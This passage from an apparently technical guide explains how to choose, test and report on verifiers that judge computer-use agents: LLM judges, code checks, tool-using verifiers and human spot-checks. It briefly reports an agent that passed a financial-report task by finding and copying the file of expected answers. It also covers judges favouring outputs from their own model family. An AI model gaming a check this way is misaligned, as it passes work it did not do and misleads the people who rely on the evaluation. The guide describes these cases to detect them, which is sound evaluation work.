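| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The panel from three developers had fewer effective votes than the panel of three Gemini models. Adding small open-weight judges to the frontier ones added more independent votes, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three top models. On a second dataset, on answer safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Independent mistakes therefore help only if the added judges are also reasonably accurate, which a team can find out only by testing them on its own kind of task.

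Even a different type of model may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took 84 of its most confident errors and gave the same items to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

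Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. Still, the median of several judges never clearly beat the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried having the cheap classifier decide the clear cases and a language model decide the rest. On most datasets, this matched the best language model at less than half its cost, but it gained little accuracy over the best single judge.

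The studies of shared errors described so far all used text, and there is less evidence from agents. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared all ten three-judge panels that can be formed from five models, using 243 agent samples. The two most accurate panels each had one judge from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. The chosen panel was right on 74.7% of samples, about as often as all five judges together. This favours mixing developers, but with 243 samples the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, and one of the lower-ranked panels included the much older GPT-4o.

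Coming from the same developer is also only a rough sign that models will make the same mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, two GPT-6 models agreed with each other about where an agent went wrong far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3, although all four come from OpenAI. The GPT-6 models tended to place the mistake early, while the older models placed it later or found none. The result of a majority vote among such judges therefore depends on how many come from each generation.

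### How membership changes the result

A panel's membership can decide which system wins. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families, 9,312 times in all. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a split decision as half a win:

| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other three |
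|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Gemma's answers won more than half of their comparisons under the Gemma judge and fewer than half under the others. The study compared other panels with a balanced one that had a judge from each family. When one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors, 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them.

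A panel made up only of Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tended to pick whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, Gemma changed its choice 78.8% of the time. A verifier that chooses between two attempts by an agent also needs to be tested with the order swapped.

The balanced panel used for comparison matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of the items where two annotators agreed, so a panel that differs from it isn't necessarily worse. These judges are all older open-weight models, but the method also applies to newer ones. A team can recompute its ranking with each judge family left out in turn, and treat any order that changes as unsettled.

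### When a second family is worth its cost

A second verifier is most useful for selecting training data, where a false positive does the most harm. The developer can discard any attempt that either verifier fails. *Fara-1.5* applies a similar rule with three verifiers. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of verifiers for computer-use agents, recommends requiring a unanimous verdict rather than a majority when reliable verdicts matter more than the number of examples.

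Suppose two verifiers each pass 20% of failures and reject 20% of successes, and the agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks. The result depends on how far their mistakes overlap. The third row borrows the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for the three top models on chat answers, and assumes that it holds among failures and successes alike:

| Rule | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Precision |
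|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Both must pass, independent mistakes | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Both must pass, correlation 0.56 | 13% | 27% | 58% |

With the measured correlation between the two verifiers' mistakes, the second verifier raises precision by 8 points, compared with the 30 it would add if their mistakes were independent. The developer also loses more of the good attempts than with one verifier. The second verifier judges only the attempts the first one passed, here 320 of every 1,000, so adding it costs less than running both on every attempt.

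A team can use a labelled sample to find out which case applies. It counts how many of the failures that its current verifier wrongly passed are rejected by the candidate, and how many correctly passed successes the candidate would also reject. If the candidate rejects 15 of 20 wrongly passed failures, the true share of such failures it would reject is probably between 53% and 89%, which is high enough to justify the expense. If it rejects 3 of 20, the money is better spent on improving the first verifier. For example, giving the WebVoyager evaluator a newer model cut its false positive rate by more than adding a second verifier with strongly correlated mistakes could.

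When a benchmark compares agents from several developers, a verifier from a second model family is worth adding if the leading agents' scores are close or one of those agents is related to the first verifier. Rescoring only those agents' attempts is usually enough. If the two verifiers rank the agents differently, the team should publish both results and look at the attempts on which the verifiers differ, because averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

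## When should a program, a tool-using verifier or a person decide instead?

A program is usually the best way to check anything the computer stores exactly, such as the total in a saved spreadsheet, as long as someone has tested the program on wrong answers as well as right ones. A verifier that can open files and query databases helps when no such program exists, but it often misreads what it finds. People are most useful for deciding what an ambiguous task means and for checking a sample of the automatic verdicts.

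### What a screenshot leaves out

Suppose an agent has to fill in a spreadsheet of sales commissions, and its last screenshot shows a total of 4,460. The screenshot doesn't show whether the agent saved the file, or whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. Some rows may be off the screen. In other software, a setting may look switched on even though the agent never pressed "Apply", and a shop's confirmation page doesn't prove that the order reached the database.

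A program can look these things up after the attempt ends. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such programs for 33 desktop applications. For an office document, the program opens the saved file or queries LibreOffice through UNO, an interface that lets other software control it. For a browser, it can use the debugging connection meant for web developers. Many applications keep their settings and records in a small SQLite database, which the program can query.

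One of the tasks uses Zotero, an application for managing research references. The agent must create a collection named "Papers", another named "Vision" inside it, and a third named "Object Detection" inside "Vision". If the list on the screen is collapsed, only "Papers" is visible. The program checks Zotero's database instead of the screen, confirming that all three collections exist and that each has the right parent. A task has about seven such checks on average, and an attempt counts as a success only if it passes all of them.

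Before running the checks, the OpenComputer software tries to save the open file in applications where saving matters. This can hide an agent's failure to save its work, so a team that wants to catch that failure should leave out the saving step.

### Programs and a model on the same 120 tasks

Wei and colleagues sent 120 finished attempts to human annotators. They then scored the same attempts with their programs and with a model verifier, using the same checklist for both:

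| | Programs | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | final state of the application, including files and databases | agent's reasoning and actions, and selected screenshots |
| Same verdict as people on the task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Same verdict as people on a checklist item | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The model first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered for each item, then scored the item from screenshots of those steps. It could request more screenshots but could not open files.

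In one example, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The correct and incorrect results look almost the same in a screenshot, but the workbook records what each cell contains. In another example, the evidence of failure was an error message in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the terminal.

A model with access to the workbook might have caught the first mistake too, so the comparison tests the evidence the verifier was given as much as the verifier itself. The choice of tasks also favours the programs. Wei and colleagues left out 17 generated tasks because code couldn't reliably check every requirement. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

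### Programs also make mistakes

The first version of the programs was much less accurate, agreeing with people on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks. More than half of the programs' final lead over the model verifier came from later repairs of faults that a model helped find.

To find faulty programs, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on at least one point in 159 tasks. The researchers traced 76 of these cases to faulty programs, and their automated repair process fixed 68.

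One fault concerned darktable, an application for organising photos. An agent had to import three pictures, rate them and give them all the same tag. It did so correctly, but the checking program looked for the tag in a database file where darktable no longer stores tag names. The program counted the resulting query error as a missing tag, so the attempt failed four of its ten checks.

This repair method can't find a mistake that the program and the model both make, because they then agree.

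In *ScaleCUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated checks on a larger scale to train agents. One model wrote each task together with its check, a second reviewed the logic, and a third tried the task in a live environment. Of the resulting checks, 94.5% ran without an error. To find out how often the checks were also right, experts reviewed 160 attempts, ten from each of 16 applications, and agreed with the checks on 82.5% of them.

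The published counts are enough to work out the error rates:

| Applications | Failures passed (FPR) | Successes rejected (FNR) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (everyday desktop software) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 13 of 82 (16%) | 78% | 0.31 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 90% | 0.80 |
| All | 11 of 43 (26%) | 17 of 117 (15%) | 82.5% | 0.57 |

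On the OSWorld applications, the generated checks passed half of the failed attempts. A check that passed every attempt would have agreed with the experts 82% of the time, slightly more often than the generated checks did. There were only 18 failed attempts, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. Even 29% is too high for a benchmark or for selecting training data.

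Such checks can still be useful as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training on these tasks raised a Qwen3.5-9B agent's score on OSWorld from 43.9% to 68.7%. Generating a task with its check cost about a dollar, and the check can score any number of attempts at little further cost.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

A common way to test a check is to see whether it passes a correct answer. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this proves little. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation and training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that automatic checks need expert attention, but the checks that failed their test came from the company's own pipeline.

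Coding models generated 603 checks for 38 office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering. All the checks gave the reference answers full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in each of the 38 documents, an error that would make the document useless to a client.

None of the 38 corrupted documents failed. In 25 cases, no check detected the change and the document received full marks. In the other 13, a check detected the wrong number, but the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it was an average over many checks. The tasks had about 16 checks each, so if all had equal weight, one failed check would lower the score by about 6%.

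Shi and colleagues recommend a *hard gate* for essential facts: a document with the wrong key number fails, however good the rest is. A developer can still use the partial score as a training signal. Shi and colleagues also recommend testing every check on a deliberately corrupted answer before using it, which is similar to the near-miss test for model verifiers described earlier. Testing each check on harmless variants also matters, because a program can be too strict, as the official rules in AgentRewardBench often were.

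Scale AI also tested a model verifier on a financial memo known to be correct. The software that prepared the memo for the model extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The model still gave credit for the charts, though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". The memo scored only 0.5 overall, and the post doesn't specify which items lost points. When a vision model read the charts too, the score rose to 0.98. The new version also detected that a chart in another agent's memo showed a loss as a gain.

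The verifier's instructions should let it answer "cannot tell", and software should treat that answer as unresolved, not as a pass. The team also needs to check the exact input the model receives for missing material, because a model can overlook a missing chart and give a confident verdict instead of answering "cannot tell".

A program that checks only the final files can miss shortcuts the agent took to produce them. One agent at Scale AI had to write two reports on financial risk. It found the file with the expected answers, copied the text and passed. The reports contained no mistakes, so only the agent's trajectory could reveal the copying. Even when code checks the result, it is worth having a model or a person look through the trajectory for this kind of shortcut.

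### Verifiers that inspect the environment

A model verifier can gather its own evidence instead of relying on a fixed set of screenshots. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes verifiers that are themselves agents and that retrieve documents, read files or query the environment, then base the verdict on the results. Their main attraction is that nobody has to write a separate check for each task.

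*AJ-Bench* measures how much tools help a verifier, using 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories. The tasks involve web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers first repeated the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the state the agent had left. The verifier then received the task, the trajectory and tools for inspecting that state. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of the same model without tools.

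The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best model without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so tools made up for most of the difference between a cheap model and a leading one.

The error rates give a more mixed picture. The table covers four of the seven types of task:

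| Task | Verifier's model | FPR, without → with tools | FNR, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | GPT-5-mini | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% |
| Excel | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |
| PowerPoint | GPT-5-mini | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% |
| PowerPoint | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Files and folders | GPT-5-mini | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% |
| Files and folders | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
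| Database | GPT-5-mini | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% |
| Database | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |

Tools reduced false rejections in seven of the eight rows, but they clearly reduced false approvals only for Excel and databases. DeepSeek with tools still passed about half of the failed attempts at file and database tasks, even though it could read every file and query every table. The Excel and PowerPoint figures come from only about 20 failed attempts each.

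Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors occurred after it had collected evidence. It misread a tool's output, or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. DeepSeek compared every file and found the seven pairs. It considered whether "all files" included the copies left behind, called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the attempt, but the benchmark's script requires the agent to move both copies.

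In another case, an agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The verifier mostly analysed that change and never examined the line with the bug. There was also a simple technical failure in which a verifier looked for a file the agent should have created and wrote that it didn't exist, but the system still recorded a pass.

Results also depend on the model and the software around it. On file tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63 with tools and 70 without them. When the researchers moved GPT-5-mini to a different agent framework, its score on one set of search tasks fell to 51, below the 61 it had reached without tools. But allowing more rounds of tool use helped on all four types of task in that test.

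A tool for searching the recording does not let a verifier inspect the environment. The verifiers that Lù and colleagues tested on long desktop recordings could choose which screenshots to open, but they had no access to the computer. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected one valid recording on the grounds that a copy of a code repository was in the wrong folder. A verifier with access to the computer could have checked this by listing the folder's contents.

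A verifier can inspect the environment only if it still exists or the researchers can recreate it. *AJ-Bench* excludes office tasks whose final state varied between repeated runs. Researchers can't repeat a purchase on a live website just to check it, so the verifier has to inspect the result before the session closes or rely on the recording.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds two sensible precautions. Its first verifier has read-only tools, so it can't alter the files it checks. It can also abstain when success depended on something temporary that the final state no longer shows. An abstention counts as a failure, which is cautious but will reject some good work. A second verifier follows the changes from one screenshot to the next and looks for the first wrong step.

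### A mixed design for a spreadsheet task

One of the OpenComputer tasks shows how these methods can work together. An agent receives a workbook of monthly sales and has to calculate commissions: 10% on sales above 20,000, 8% on sales of at least 10,000 and 5% otherwise. It then adds a summary sheet with the totals. Suppose the user also wants a short note explaining who earned the most and why, and that there are four salespeople:

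| Sales | Correct rate | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 10% | 2,400 |
| 12,000 | 8% | 960 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
| Total | | 4,460 |

**Code checks the total.** After the attempt, a program opens the saved workbook and recalculates the commissions from the original sales figures, not from the agent's copy. If the agent wrote "more than 10,000" instead of "at least 10,000" in its formula, the third salesperson gets 500 and the total is 4,160. The sheet would look normal in a screenshot, but the attempt fails because a correct total is required. The program also changes one sales figure in a copy of the workbook and checks whether the total updates, which catches an agent that typed in the numbers instead of using formulas.

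Before using the program, the team checks that it passes a correct workbook, passes a correct one with different column widths, and fails one with the 4,160 error.

**A model judges the explanation.** A good note might explain that the first salesperson earned more than half of the commission because only her sales exceeded 20,000. A program that searched for her name and the figure 2,400 could pass that note, but it could also pass one that gave the reason as her having the most customers, even though the workbook contains no customer data. The model receives the task, the note and the workbook, and it can answer "cannot tell".

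The model also checks the total, before it sees the program's result. This makes it possible to notice when one of them is wrong:

| Total, according to program and model | Explanation, according to model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both say right | good | pass |
| both say right | poor | fail |
| both say wrong | any | fail |
| they disagree | any | a person decides |
| both say right | cannot tell | a person decides |

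**A person reviews the disagreements and a random sample of passes.** Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 600 pass, 340 fail and 60 go to a person. The person also reviews 100 randomly chosen passes. At five minutes each, the 160 reviews take about 13 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 attempts.

The random sample is meant to catch mistakes that the program and the model share. If the person finds 3 bad attempts among the 100, about 18 of the 600 passes are probably wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 51. The sample covers only passes, so the person would also need to review some of the 340 failures to estimate how many good attempts the system rejected.

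Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the automatic ones, because the annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study often changed their minds after reading the verifier's reasoning. A developer who trains on many thousands of attempts can't have a person spot-check every verdict, but a benchmark may allow more review. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, a GPT-5.5 verifier opened the agents' files and a co-author spot-checked every verdict.

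Some disagreements will come from ambiguity in the task. If the instruction doesn't say whether the total should include a salesperson who left during the month, the program and the model may give different answers that are both reasonable. A person should settle that question once, correct the instruction or the program, and run the program again on all the saved workbooks. Rerunning it costs almost nothing and, unlike asking a model again, gives the same result for the same file every time. If the instruction changed, though, the agent has to attempt the task again, because the old attempts answered a different request.

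## How should a team choose a verifier for a given use?

A team should decide which kind of verifier mistake would do it more harm, then look for the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes of that kind on attempts by its own agents. It should consider price and speed last, because the harm from a cheap verifier's mistakes can outweigh the savings.

1. **State the use and the costlier mistake.** For training data, it is usually worse to pass a failure than to reject a success. For a benchmark score, both mistakes matter. If the agent can try again after a rejection, a false rejection mostly costs computing time. The team should also write down what counts as success in awkward cases. Rosset and colleagues, for example, count it as a success when an agent stops before paying because nobody authorised the payment.
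2. **Confirm that the verifier can read the evidence.** The team sends it the longest real trajectories and checks that nothing was cut off. If agents type commands, the input has to include the terminal output, as it does for the judge that Hu and colleagues use.
3. **Test the candidates on blind human labels.** The labelled attempts should come from the agents and tasks that the verifier will judge.
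4. **Compare the mistakes by agent and by developer.** A verifier that is more lenient towards one agent can put the wrong one first.
5. **Measure repeatability.** The team runs each remaining candidate several times on the same attempts and counts the verdicts that change.
6. **Compare price and speed** among the candidates that are accurate enough.

If no candidate passes the first five steps, the team needs a program, a human reviewer or a more modest claim.

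### One choice with two answers

Rosset and colleagues' test of scoring models, described earlier, includes two good candidates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The error rates in the first two rows come from that test, and the other rows apply those rates to two hypothetical agents with 1,000 attempts each:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FNR (successes rejected) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FPR (failures passed) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
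| **Training data, agent succeeds on 20%** | | |
| Successes passed | 172 | 144 |
| Failures passed | 96 | 0 |
| Precision | 64% | 100% |
| **Benchmark score, agent succeeds on 80%** | | |
| Measured success rate | 71.2% | 57.6% |

GPT-5.2 is the better choice for training data, because with GPT-5.1 more than a third of the selected examples would be failures. GPT-5.2 is stricter, so collecting 1,000 good examples takes about 6,900 attempts, compared with 5,800 for GPT-5.1. If an attempt costs 50 cents, the difference is about $570, which is probably less than the harm from the roughly 560 failures that GPT-5.1 would let in.

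GPT-5.1 gives a more accurate benchmark score for the strong agent, 9 points below its true success rate compared with 22 points below for GPT-5.2. The better choice depends on the agent, though. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, the score would be 26.8% with GPT-5.1 and 14.4% with GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 would be slightly closer.

If the team only wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one, the choice between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 hardly matters. A true gain of 10 points would appear as 7.4 points with GPT-5.1 and 7.2 with GPT-5.2, if each verifier's error rates stay the same for both versions of the agent.

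All these figures are based on error rates measured on Fara-7B, so a team would have to remeasure them on its own agent before relying on either verifier.

### How many labels does the test need?

The 100% precision in the table depends on GPT-5.2 having passed none of only about 59 failures. If a verifier's true FPR is f, the chance that it rejects all of n failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

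n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

With n = 59, f is 5%, so the true FPR could still be about 5%. At that rate, GPT-5.2 would pass 40 failures along with 144 successes, and its precision would drop from 100% to 78%. Its FPR averaged 1% in three other runs on the same attempts, so it does sometimes pass a failure.

A tighter bound takes many more labels, especially for a good agent, because most of its attempts are successes and reveal nothing about the FPR:

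| To rule out an FPR above | Failures needed if the verifier passes none | Failures needed if it passes one | Attempts to label, agent succeeds on 20% | Attempts to label, agent succeeds on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 74 | 295 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 187 | 745 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 374 | 1,495 |

(The last two columns assume that the verifier passes none of the failures.)

A team that selects training data can avoid most of this work by labelling a random sample of the attempts that the verifier *passed*. If people find no failures among 59 passed attempts, precision is probably at least 95%. If the team used the FPR instead, GPT-5.2 would have to reject more than 300 failed attempts without passing any to support the same conclusion for an agent that succeeds on 20% of its tasks. Sampling only passed attempts doesn't measure how many successes the verifier rejects, so it isn't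 enough for a benchmark.

A team needs a separate sample of successes to estimate the FNR. GPT-5.2's FNR of 0.28 comes from about 81 successes, so its margin of error is about ±10 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 310 successes.

It takes fewer labels to show that one candidate is stricter than another, as long as both judge the same attempts. GPT-5.1 passed about 7 failures that GPT-5.2 rejected. If the two models were equally strict, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 7 going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁷, or 1.6%. GPT-5.2 was also stricter when each model wrote its own rubrics, with an FPR of 0.00 compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.1. So the data support choosing GPT-5.2 as the stricter model, even though they can't show that its FPR is close to zero.

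### How two benchmark teams chose

Ma and colleagues give an unusually full account of how they chose the judge for MM-ToolSandBox. They compared four models on the 100 expert-labelled attempts described earlier, 44 of which were successes:

| Judge | FPR | FNR | Kappa | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 51 |
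| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 28 |

They chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet over the Qwen model, which had a slightly higher kappa, because they preferred a judge that rarely passes a failure. Claude passed 2 of the 56 failures and Qwen passed 10. GPT-5.4 also passed only 2, but it rejected 18 successes and Claude rejected 12, so it had no advantage over Claude on this sample.

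It was right to consider the more harmful mistake first and overall agreement second. But a team that wanted average scores close to the truth would have had reason to prefer Gemini to Claude, whose scores are only lower bounds. Gemini passed 46 attempts, the closest of any judge to the experts' 44, because its 9 false positives and 7 false negatives nearly cancelled out.

The choice of judge had a large effect on the published numbers. An agent running on Qwen 3.5-27B had a success rate of 34.9% under the Claude judge, 39.5% under Gemini and 47.3% under the larger Qwen model. The ranking of the agents was almost the same under all three.

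The test was weaker on the fourth step of the procedure. The 100 attempts were split evenly among five agent configurations, which left an average of about 11 failures each. Even if a judge passes none of 11 failures, its true FPR for that configuration could be as high as 24%. Rescoring every attempt with judges from two other developers partly made up for this by showing that the ranking didn't depend on one developer's model, but it couldn't reveal a mistake that all three judges shared.

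Ma and colleagues also gave the experts the same information as the judge, including the list of database changes. This makes the comparison fair, but if that information had left out something important, the experts and the judge could have made the same mistake. A team therefore has to check the evidence before it compares verdicts.

For OSWorld-Pro, that check narrowed the choice to the GPT-5.6 models, because only they accepted a whole trajectory in one request. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which was the most accurate of these at judging whether subgoals were complete.

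Wang and colleagues' argument about self-preference is less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the agents it scored, and they were reassured that it gave four other agents higher scores than itself. Those four, all Claude models, scored between 75.7% and 77.7%, and Sol gave itself 74.8%. If Sol's true score were 70%, self-preference could have added almost 5 points and Sol would still have come fifth. Human labels for Sol's attempts and some of the Claude attempts would have been a much better test.

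Both teams measured repeatability through averages. When Ma and colleagues repeated the judging, success rates varied with a standard deviation of less than 1.3%. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average accuracy score differed by no more than 0.6% over three runs, so they ran each judge only once after that. Averages can hide unstable verdicts. A verifier could pass 50 of 100 attempts in each of two runs but pass different attempts each time, which matters a lot to someone choosing training data.

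### Price and speed

Wang and colleagues published what each judge would cost at OpenAI's list prices, without discounts for repeated input. The table divides their totals by the 305 tasks:

| Judge | Reasoning setting | Subgoals judged correctly | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | highest | 94.1% | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 83.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | highest | 93.9% | $0.51 |
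| GPT-5.6 Terra | none | 91.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | highest | 91.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 84.3% | $0.03 |

Terra at its highest setting was almost as accurate as Sol for about 60% of the price. Turning off Sol's reasoning lowered its accuracy by 10 points and saved only a quarter of the cost, because most of the cost comes from reading the trajectory. A team that needs to save money would do better to try a smaller model at a high setting than a large model at a low one.

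Luna costs a sixteenth as much as Sol and is only 3 points less accurate per subgoal. Luna may be accurate enough for an average score, but the gap is much wider for a team that needs a correct verdict on each whole task. If mistakes were independent, Luna would judge every subgoal correctly in about 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for Sol.

A team should also compare the price of a verdict with the cost of the attempt. Running GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent cost $9.56 per task, so an 82-cent verdict from Sol adds about 9%. Running Luna as an agent cost $0.51 per task, so judging its work with Sol would cost more than the work itself. For 100,000 training attempts, Sol's verdicts would cost about $82,000 and Luna's about $5,000. At that scale, it is worth paying for enough human labels to find out whether Luna is accurate enough as a judge.

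Speed depends more on how many requests must run one after another than on the total number. Wang and colleagues first used a separate request for each pairing of a step with a subgoal. An average attempt has 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so this took about 500 requests, but they could all run at the same time. The next design told the judge which subgoals earlier steps had targeted. This cut the number to about 55, but each request had to wait for the previous one, which made the judge much slower. The final design used one request, but it ruled out most models.

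The Universal Verifier makes 65 requests for a typical attempt, and 57 of them run in two parallel batches. One batch rates the 47 screenshots, and the other extracts evidence from the 10 that matter most. The other eight requests write and check the rubric, score the attempt and reach the verdict. If these eight run one after another, the whole process takes about ten rounds of requests.

A team can reduce the cost without changing the model that gives the final verdict. Rosset and colleagues suggest using a smaller model, such as o4-mini, to rate the screenshots, which accounts for most of the requests. Taking three votes instead of one repeats only the verifier's last three steps, so it adds only six requests but can't recover a screenshot that an earlier step missed.

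A verifier's speed matters most when an agent needs feedback while it works. A benchmark can run overnight, so a slower verifier is no disadvantage there.

### Fixing the version and reporting the score

The worked example also shows why a team should keep using the same exact version of its verifier. Suppose the team scores an agent with GPT-5.1 one month and GPT-5.2 the next. The agent still succeeds on 80% of its tasks, but its measured success rate falls from 71.2% to 57.6%. Without a record of the change in verifier, the team would probably look for a fault in the agent.

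A team should record the verifier's reasoning setting along with the model's name, because the setting alone moved Sol's accuracy by 10 points, as the table of prices shows. The team should also save the instructions, the rules for selecting screenshots and the rubric for each task. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the variation between their runs to the model writing different rubrics from the same instructions, so using the same saved rubric for every agent on a task removes a source of noise and makes the comparison fairer.

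A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as happened with GPT-4V, the original WebVoyager evaluator. Ma and colleagues point out that anyone can reproduce their results with the open-weight Qwen judge, without depending on a company's service. Their main judge is a commercial model, so the Qwen scores provide a second reference that should remain available. A team that has to replace its verifier should first run the old and new ones on the same stored attempts, then rescore earlier agents with the new one before comparing them with later agents.

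A published score should come with enough detail for a reader to judge how far off it may be. For example, a report might state that an agent passed 288 of 500 tasks (57.6%) according to GPT-5.2, give the date, settings and instructions, and add that on 200 blind-labelled attempts by the same agent, the verifier passed 1 of 40 failures and rejected 45 of 160 successes. A reader can then see that 57.6% is much too low. If the report gave only "78% agreement with humans", roughly what these counts amount to, the reader couldn't tell whether the score was too high or too low. A comparison between agents should give these counts for each agent and name any developer that an agent shares with the verifier.

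### When to test again

**A new agent** can fail in different ways from the previous one. On WebTailBench, the Universal Verifier, which sorts errors by type, recorded 1.08 false or invented claims per attempt for Fara-7B and 0.99 errors of execution or strategy, such as skipping a step. For GPT-5, it recorded 0.50 and 1.05. A test on Fara-7B's attempts therefore largely measures how well a verifier catches invented claims, while GPT-5 more often fails by carrying out the task badly. Further training can also change how an agent fails. If the team used the verifier's verdicts to select the training data, the agent may have learned to make the errors the verifier tends to miss, so the team should label a fresh sample of passed attempts after each round.

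A verifier that performs well on one kind of task can perform poorly on another. Ma and colleagues also used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to judge whether the simulated user in each conversation had behaved plausibly. It detected only 4 of the 10 conversations with implausible user behavior and wrongly rejected 17 of the other 90. Its kappa was 0.14, compared with 0.71 when it judged the agents in the same conversations.

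A new version of the verifier is the easiest change to test, because the team can run it on attempts that people have already labelled. A new agent or a new kind of task requires new labels. The team should set aside some of the labelled attempts and not look at them while it adjusts the verifier's instructions.
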